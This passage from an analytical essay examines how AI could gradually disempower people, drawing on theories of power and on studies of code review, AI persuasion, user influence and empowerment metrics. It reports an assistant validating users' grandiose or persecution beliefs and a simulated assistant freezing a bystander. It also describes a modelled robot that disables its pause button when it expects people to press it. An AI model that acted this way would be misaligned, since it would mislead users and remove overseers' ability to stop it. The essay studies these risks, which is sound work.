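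Their main example is housing in American cities. From the start of its mortgage programme until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on close to a third of new homes, and less than 2% of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. The officials who ran the programme clearly had power over black families. By 2008 no government agency discriminated in this way. But the programme had helped to create white neighbourhoods whose residents wanted to protect the value of their homes and keep local taxes low. In pursuing those interests, the residents limited where poorer black families could live, even if no resident intended to. Hayward thinks this is still a matter of power, because people created these constraints and could change them.

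Lukes replies that people can study and oppose unjust structures without calling them powerful. On his view, agents have power only when they could act otherwise. If structures leave someone only one course of action, that person is powerless and merely passes on what the structures dictate. He also worries that blaming the system lets powerful people escape responsibility. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first to respond. A sheriff in Michigan, whose governor had asked him to wait for a formal request, sent help anyway. So people often dispute how far rules really prevent someone from acting, and officials have an interest in exaggerating how much the rules constrain them.

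Hayward accepts that talk of structures can serve as an excuse, but thinks talk of agents can too. If only people who are individually to blame have power, homeowners can say that the housing pattern is nobody's doing and leave it alone. Following Young, she holds that people can share a political responsibility to change what they produce together, even if none of them is at fault.

The dialogue ends with a scene from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says he has his orders from the bank, and the bank has its orders from the East. When the farmer asks whom he can shoot, the driver says there may be nobody.

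Lukes counts people as powerful if they could help to remedy a problem, even if they did nothing to cause it. On his view, the five committee members should look for someone who could still put things right. If Parliament could pass a law against giving votes to AI agents, it has power, and people have kept some control even though these five have lost theirs. But in the future that Kulveit and his colleagues fear, Parliament and anyone else the five might turn to would be in much the same position as the committee. If nobody could act otherwise, Lukes would have to say that nobody was powerful.

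Hayward's view has a related problem, because she counts structural constraints as power when people can remedy them. A permanent loss of control might no longer meet this condition, so it would stop counting as a power relation just when it was at its worst. She could reply that we can still criticise the loss because people caused it and could have avoided it, but that criticism would come too late to be of much use.

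Hayward's *On Power and Responsibility* (2006) also argues that power relations are more legitimate the more they enable the people they affect to shape and reshape them. With two agents on the committee, any four of the five people can change who has a vote. With four agents, it takes all five, and with six, even all five can't do it alone. An analyst can use this standard to see earlier that the committee is getting worse, without having to decide who has power over it.

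Wartenberg's peripheral agents also help to describe how such a process keeps going. A manager replaces her staff because she expects her competitors to replace theirs and her investors to notice, and her competitors replace their staff for the same reason. Each is peripheral to the others. But the universities kept a particular teacher's power in place, whereas these managers may constrain one another without keeping anyone's power in place.

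Lazar would describe the managers differently. He says that structures often determine who has power over whom, but that "all power is ultimately exercised by agents", and that other concepts are adequate for describing how structures affect people's prospects. He adopts this view only for his chapter and says he can't settle the dispute there. His approach is reasonable as long as someone uses those other concepts to study what structures do. His questions about degree, scope and concentration are all about how much power a given party has, so an analyst who asked nothing else might find no party to ask about and conclude that all was well.

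Perhaps the two sides don't need to agree. In *Agency and structure* (2008), Dowding argues that structural and agential accounts can both describe the world without contradicting each other, and that the choice between them depends on what we want to know and whom we want to hold responsible. Bates (2010), however, argues in *Re-structuring Power* that neither Lukes nor Hayward fully shows how power exists in both structure and agency, which leaves some cases unexplained. Dowding's answer is mostly enough for judging human control, because the five can't sell the garden whether we say that the voting rules now have power over them or that nobody does.

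### Would a few people gain what the rest lose?

Some critics doubt that the loss would be so widely shared. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the story end with power in the hands of a few people, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their users don't share. People might stop earning wages, but some would still receive income from capital they owned. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. People with money would also have a large say in what culture AI produced, since they would pay for it.

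According to the critique, it is also unclear how the process could disempower the heads of the leading states and AI companies. There may be only a few dozen of them, and truthful AI systems would warn them of what is coming, so it should be fairly easy for them to agree to stop. The critique's rough guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

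History gives some reason to doubt that owning capital is enough to keep power. As *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out, aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, yet failed to keep their relative power. Duvenaud, talking to Robert Wiblin, makes a similar point about kings, who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. But in both cases other people, such as factory owners and voters, gained power, so these examples don't show that everyone can lose it.

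The critique itself describes how that might happen if AI systems were somewhat misaligned but weren't seeking power. Suppose two business owners control 50 units of resources each. The first lets her AI agents act freely, and the second supervises his closely. Some years later she controls 45 units and he controls 25, while the agents spend the other 30 on aims that neither owner shares. Her share of the resources people control has risen from 50% to 64%, so handing over decisions has helped her compete with him. Yet together they now control 70 units, down from 100. If enough owners reason as she does, the total that people control can keep shrinking even though each owner is trying to get ahead.

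People might also notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and his colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the conflict and political mobilisation that have accompanied earlier technologies. He adds that expectations can change what happens, as when customers who expect a bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of disempowerment might therefore set off a political upheaval before AI systems had taken over much. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise suggests that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond.

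Jedlička is right that a forecast which leaves out resistance is incomplete, and he presents his historical comparisons as illustrations, not as proof that people would resist successfully. But resistance often works through strikes, boycotts and votes, and the gradual disempowerment argument is that AI would weaken these. Waiting can also make resistance harder. On the housing committee, the five could have reversed the first step even with one member against, but the second only if they were unanimous, so someone who waited for clear evidence of a problem would have needed more support to act.

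### Can people gain enough to make up for it?

The day Kulveit posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on an online forum, Matthew Barnett commented that peaceful disempowerment might be a good thing. He too used the example of the aristocracy. It lost influence as a class, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. AI systems could likewise come to hold most of the world's power while trading with people to the benefit of both. He added that AI systems may matter morally, in which case their gains should count too.

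Barnett was writing mainly about well-being, but the same argument applies to abilities. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and it grows by 5% a year, while AI systems own the other 1% and theirs grows by 10%. After a hundred years, people have about 130 times as much capital as they started with, but their share has fallen to 49%. They have become far more powerful if ability depends on how much they have, but have lost about half their power if it depends on their share.

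Which of these matters depends on the outcome, as with the art collector who doubled her money and was still outbid. People could buy far more medicine, travel and music, but they could not count on outcompeting the AI systems for a particular piece of land or for influence over a particular law. On the housing committee, five votes lose to six however many roofs are repaired. So the gains may be a good reason not to mind losing control, but they don't show that people have kept it.

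This also leaves room for disagreement about how bad the loss would be. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that, according to Bales, many of the ways humanity could be disempowered might fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The five residents, for example, may live very comfortably in a building they no longer run.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase "our effective control", because such systems would be more competent and less selfish than people. If the six agents always voted for what the five would want on reflection, the association would probably serve its residents better than before. But like the people of the first island, the residents would be lucky rather than in control, because they couldn't take back the votes if the agents turned against them.

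A more serious worry about Barnett's view is whether the gains would last. He compares people in such a future to retirees, who live well without working because the law protects their savings. He also points out that any one person is extremely weak compared with the rest of humanity combined, yet most people don't live in fear of everyone else. Others in the discussion asked whether chimpanzees could ever have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat, and whether AI systems that invested better than people would eventually own everything.

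Barnett's comparison with retirees is reassuring only if the law would go on protecting people who had little influence over it. Retirees can vote, and most younger people expect to retire, which gives them a reason to keep pensions safe. AI systems might have a similar reason to respect property if they owned some and needed the same courts to defend it. But they might find it easy to keep the protections that matter to them and drop the ones that matter only to people. Anyone who thinks the gains make up for the loss of control therefore has to explain what would protect those gains once people could no longer insist on that protection.

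The housing association could avoid this choice by letting the agents organise repairs and give advice without giving them votes. The residents would then have most of the benefits and could still sell the garden. If whole societies could do the same, they wouldn't have to weigh new abilities against lost control. Kulveit and his colleagues doubt that societies could, because they expect that associations, firms and states that wait for human approval will lose out to those that don't.

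## What current measurements of human power and AI influence register

Software companies are a good place to look for signs that firms have stopped waiting for human approval, because programmers keep detailed records of who approved what. A programmer usually proposes a change by submitting a "pull request", and a colleague reads and comments on it before the change becomes part of the program.

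### Who still reads the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company under a mandate to double its output. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

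These percentages don't show how much the total number of pull requests grew. For every 100 at the start, there were later 310. People reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the later 310, so the number they reviewed more than doubled, but the number nobody reviewed grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

The people who still reviewed code seem to have remained careful. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. The company kept up by letting work bypass its reviewers, and late in the period it began using AI review with automatic approval.

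Evidence from other organisations is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI software in public on GitHub. For pull requests with no trace of AI, the share reviewed by another person stayed at its early 2024 level of about 80%. For those with traces of AI, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.

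An invented example shows how weighting can do this. Nine developers each submit 10 changes and get 8 of them reviewed. A tenth, who runs many AI agents at once, submits 110 and gets 33 reviewed. If we count changes, people reviewed 105 out of 200, or about 53%. If we count each developer equally, the average review rate is 75%. The 75% figure better describes how developers typically behave, but the 53% figure is better for judging control because it shows how much of the code a second person has looked at.

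*Comprehension Audits* did find a group like the tenth developer: contributors it calls "fleet operators", whose review rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI probably doesn't explain the whole difference between them and everyone else.

Code that people write together with AI may get even less scrutiny. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied, most such pull requests closed without explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who didn't own the code they were changing. Developers with little ownership got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

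Companies have a reason to let this happen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The 80% is Anthropic's own figure. Suppose a change used to take 8 hours to write and 2 to review, and AI now writes it in 1. Review used to take 2 of 10 hours and now takes 2 of 3, so the company could save more time by reviewing less than by writing even faster.

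The growth in output shows that these companies have gained power-to. The review rates are harder to interpret as evidence of control, because they record what people did, and Morriss warned against confusing a power with its exercise. A company that reviews 68% of its changes might be able to review all of them. At the company with the mandate, that would require each reviewer to review about 2.3 times as many changes as reviewers did at the start. Another company might review everything and still have little control, because its reviewers can't follow the code or can't get a change rejected once the AI reviewer has passed it. Review rates therefore measure neither power-to nor power-over, though a steep fall is a good reason to check whether people could still stop a change they didn't want.

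### Persuasion as a test of Dahl's formula

Experiments on persuasion come closer to measuring power-over. Dahl's M compares how likely someone is to do something if another party intervenes with how likely they are to do it otherwise, and an experiment with a control group can estimate both probabilities.

Part of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more. Relative to a control group, AI also raised donations to charity by between 16.6 and 26.0 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for the canvassers.

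Dahl's formula is about what people do, so it applies more directly to the donations than to the attitudes. If we read the percentage points as changes in the chance that someone gives, M is about 0.066 for the canvassers and at least 0.166 for AI. The number of conversations could matter more than this difference. At these values, a canvasser who had 10,000 conversations in a career would produce about 660 extra donations, while an AI system that had a million conversations would produce about 166,000.

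This measures power-over by Dahl's definition. It may not by Morriss's narrower definition, which requires changing the terms of another person's choice, because someone who declines to donate keeps her money whether a canvasser or an AI system asked her. Participants rated AI higher on all seven mechanisms that the researchers thought might lead someone to give, including information about the cause and about what a donation achieves, as well as various kinds of emotional pressure. M would be the same whether AI persuaded people with accurate information or by making them feel guilty, but Lukes would want to know which it was.

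M also doesn't show whose power it is. The AI argued for donations because the researchers had asked it to, and it would presumably have argued for something else if asked, so the power probably belonged more to the researchers than to the AI. The comparison with human skill has limits too, because it covers only 19 people from one firm, and someone who is good at persuading people on their doorsteps may be less good at persuading them by typing.

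### Conversations that users like

Researchers choose the target in a persuasion experiment, but an AI assistant may influence people in ordinary conversations without anyone having chosen one. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It found severe forms of what it calls disempowerment potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

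In some of these conversations, the assistant told a user who felt persecuted that he was right, or agreed that he had some grand identity. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people it had heard about only from the user, or wrote an entire personal message that the user seemed to send word for word. Such conversations were substantially more common when people talked about relationships and lifestyle, and they became more common over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential.

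The ratings suggest that satisfaction is an unreliable measure of control. A company that trained its assistant to get good ratings might unintentionally make this kind of influence more common, and its users would report that the service was improving.

The study is about something close to Lukes's third dimension of power, but it records only the potential to shape what people believe and want. A man who asks an assistant to write to his sister may already know what he wants to tell her and need help only with spelling. To tell whether the assistant changed his mind, a researcher would need to know what he would have written without it. Even if it did change his mind, the assistant or its owner would have power over him, in Abizadeh's sense, only if one of them favoured the result. The study therefore measures neither power-to nor power-over, although it shows where to look for a loss of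 both.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

Some researchers have tried to measure capacities directly, which review rates and conversation records can't do. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single quantity that would explain why a bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money. They thought all three gain options by doing so. They saw a similar idea in the board game Othello, where strategy had a breakthrough when players learned to value the number of moves open to them.

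Counting an agent's possible actions isn't enough, because different actions can have the same result. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore borrowed a concept from the theory of communication. They treated the agent's action as a message and what the agent senses afterwards as the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the most information that the signal can carry about the message, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

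E = max I(A; S), taken over all p(a)

A is the action, or series of actions, that the agent takes, S is what it senses afterwards, and p(a) is the probability with which it chooses each action. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, or how much someone who knew S would learn on average about A. To calculate it, we add up the following term for every combination of an action a and a result s:

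p(a) × p(s|a) × log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors to four different rooms and picks each door with probability 1/4. Each room then has a probability of 1/4, and once we know which door she chose, the probability of the room behind it rises to 1. Each door contributes 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 1/2 bit, so the total is 2 bits. No other way of choosing gives a higher total, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the doors led to the same room, it would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and if all four did, it would be zero.

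Because the formula takes a maximum ("max"), it separates a power from its exercise, as Morriss recommends. If she always goes to the kitchen, nobody learns anything by finding her there, so the mutual information is zero. But her empowerment is still 2 bits, because she could have chosen differently. The formula is therefore a good measure of power-to. By this measure, the cheese exporter started with 2 bits (4 countries) and now has 6 bits (64 countries) with the system's help, or 1 bit (2 countries) without it.

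An analyst has to decide how the system behaves before calculating either figure, and that decision can leave out power-over. Suppose a guard has the keys to the four doors, which puts the woman under his power. If he always leaves them open, her empowerment is 2 bits, the same as if there were no guard. If he locks all four on a random 1% of days, it falls only slightly, to 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 bits.

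Klyubin and his colleagues also count only effects that the agent can perceive. They point out that a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result. Their restriction makes sense for a robot that has to learn from its own sensors, but less sense for a voter who helps to defeat a law and never hears about it.

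### When an assistant helps one person at another's expense

A measure of one person's capacities can still show some conflicts of power if an analyst applies it to several people separately. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an AI assistant that served only the user. All three shared a 25-square grid containing walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a goal, which moved whenever they reached it.

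The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then tested each of four types of assistant in 100 random layouts, comparing the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

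| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had any reason to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and ended up standing on the goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The user never needed to go there, so the assistant left the box where it was.

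In that second layout, the useful assistant counts as disempowering the bystander because it is compared with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. If the comparison were with having no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing.

The last row of the table shows most clearly that this measure detects the use of power over the bystander and misses power that goes unused. Both assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps at any time, so they had the same power over it. But the bystander lost empowerment in 96% of layouts with one assistant and in 27% with the other. Yang and her colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze it to get rid of them, while the other already expected the bystander to move at random. An assistant that could freeze the bystander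 at any time but never did would score well.

Part of the reason is that Yang and colleagues leave out the maximum. They use the mutual information produced by how everyone in the simulation behaves, so the woman who always goes to the kitchen would score zero. This measure is easier to estimate, but it no longer distinguishes having a power from using it.

The researchers also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where serving the user alone had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The experiments used small grids where nobody learned to avoid the assistant, so the percentages don't predict how often real assistants will disempower bystanders. But the study does show that helping one person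 can reduce another's power-to without anyone intending it.

### Counting the goals that people could reach

Engineers could also build a measure of human power into an AI system and instruct the system to increase it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure for this purpose. It is based on how many different goals a person could attain if she had them:

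W = log₂ [V(g₁)² + V(g₂)² + … ]

Each V is the probability that she would attain a particular goal if she aimed for it. With four doors that lead reliably to four rooms, the sum is 4 and W is 2 bits, the same as her empowerment. If she mixes up the doors and reaches the room she wants only 90% of the time, the sum is 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 and W falls to 1.70 bits. Because the probabilities are squared, W is higher for two certain outcomes (1 bit) than for four outcomes that she can each attain only half the time (0 bits).

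Heitzig and Potham tested the idea on a simulated robot that shared a small grid with a person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

Their measure also adds up the power of different people, which requires a rule for how much one person's gain offsets another's loss. A person with W bits of power contributes −2^(−W) to the total. Two people with 1 bit each, enough for one choice between two options, give −1/2 − 1/2 = −1. If one of them loses that choice, her contribution falls to −1. The other's contribution stays below zero however much power he gains, so his gain can never bring the total back to −1.

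In a later version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, let the analyst choose how strongly to protect people in her position. At one setting, large enough gains for eight others who also start with 1 bit can make up for her loss, but no gains for seven can. This is a serious attempt to provide the common scale that the summing claim needs. It also shows how much a total depends on the analyst's choice of weights, and Heitzig and Potham call these settings normative.

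The 2025 version of the measure calculates what a woman can attain by averaging over all the goals that other people might have. A friendly neighbour who could block her path lowers her score, because he would block it if he had certain other goals. This resembles Dowding's 1996 definition, which varies everyone else's preferences. But the measure calculates her chances from what the robot actually plans to do, without varying the robot's goals. The robot's unused power to block her path can therefore lower her score only by making her cautious. The 2025 version assumes she expects the worst that the robot hasn't committed to avoiding, so she may avoid a path that the robot would have left open.

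Their robot's pause button shows why this is a problem. In a simulation in the 2026 paper, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 while it is paused. Being able to pause it adds 1 bit. As a rule of thumb, the robot leaves the button working only if the expected loss from pausing is smaller than that 1 bit. It disables the button if it expects her to press it with a probability of more than about 1/11 at each opportunity. She would then lose control over the robot because she was likely to use that control, and the robot would calculate that this made her more powerful.

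The measure counts the loss of the button as 1 bit, but the total puts that bit on the same scale as the robot's help. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham consider, the robot leaves the pause button on and disables only a second button that would destroy it. They acknowledge that the robot might sometimes refuse to let people pause it, and they ask for independent critics to test the whole approach.

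The 2026 paper doesn't study people's ability to affect other people's power, so it leaves out much of what Lukes and Wartenberg care about. But a note in the paper suggests that one could calculate a group's power from the goals its members could reach together. That would help measure the loss in the housing association, whose five residents lost an ability they had only as a group.

An appendix to the same paper suggests making the robot plan for the possibility that it will break down, or become corrupted and work against people. This should discourage it from making people too dependent on it. This proposal comes closer to testing human control than anything else in these measures. But the robot would still average over the possibilities, and if it considered a breakdown very unlikely, what people could do without it would hardly affect the total. An analyst who wants to know about control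 needs to measure separately what people could do without the robot.

### Measuring what people can decide without cooperation

To get that figure, researchers would have to watch people try to make decisions while an AI system or its supplier wasn't cooperating. Suppose 30 towns use the same AI system to handle applications for building permits and shop licences. Researchers could give each town's officials realistic but invented cases and an isolated copy of the system, so that no real applicant would be harmed.

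The researchers would first list the matters to be decided, such as whether a bar may stay open until 2 a.m. The list should include decisions about the system itself, such as whether to switch to another supplier. Residents should help write the list, because officials may no longer think of some matters as theirs to decide.

For each case, a coin toss would determine whether the officials must try to bring about an outcome or its opposite. The measure of their control would be the chance of the outcome when they seek it minus its chance when they seek the opposite, which has the same form as Dahl's M. If the system would have granted the licence whatever the officials wanted, the difference is zero, so officials aren't counted as having control just because they got the outcome they wanted.

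The officials would then work under several conditions. In some cases the system would be unavailable. In others, testers would play an uncooperative system or supplier and do whatever the real one could do, such as delay a file, slant a summary or threaten to end the contract. Towns that hadn't yet adopted the system would provide a comparison. The results might look like this:

| Condition | Chance of the outcome if officials seek it | Chance if they seek the opposite | Difference |
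|---|---|---|---|
| Town has not adopted the system | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| System and supplier cooperate | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| System is unavailable | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| System resists, supplier helps officials | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| System and supplier both resist | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

With these invented numbers, a study that covered only the first two rows would find that AI had made the officials much better at getting things done. The third row suggests that they have come to depend on it, perhaps because experienced staff have left. The last row shows little human control, as defined earlier. Since the officials do well against the system when the supplier helps them, the supplier holds most of the power over them. If the fourth row were as low as the fifth, the supplier could not control its own system.

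Two hundred cases under each condition, half in each direction, would be enough to estimate each difference to within about 0.14. The researchers would need more if cases from the same town had similar outcomes, as they probably would. They should also repeat the study every year with the same list of matters. A rise in the second row together with a fall in the last would be direct evidence that people were losing control while becoming able to do more.

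Because the study assigns officials their aims by coin toss, it can't detect whether the system has influenced what they want. A second experiment could test this. For six months, the system would leave material about late opening hours out of its briefings in half of the towns, chosen at random. If officials in the two groups came to want different things, the researchers could check whether the difference suited the supplier.

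The results would also depend on how well the testers imitated an uncooperative supplier and how long each trial lasted. Officials might get through two weeks without the system by putting off hard cases, which they couldn't do for a year. Even a town whose officials could manage for a year might not dare to try if builders would go to neighbouring towns that decide faster. Some of the trials should therefore last months, and the researchers should record what each town lost by going without the system as well as what its officials managed to decide.
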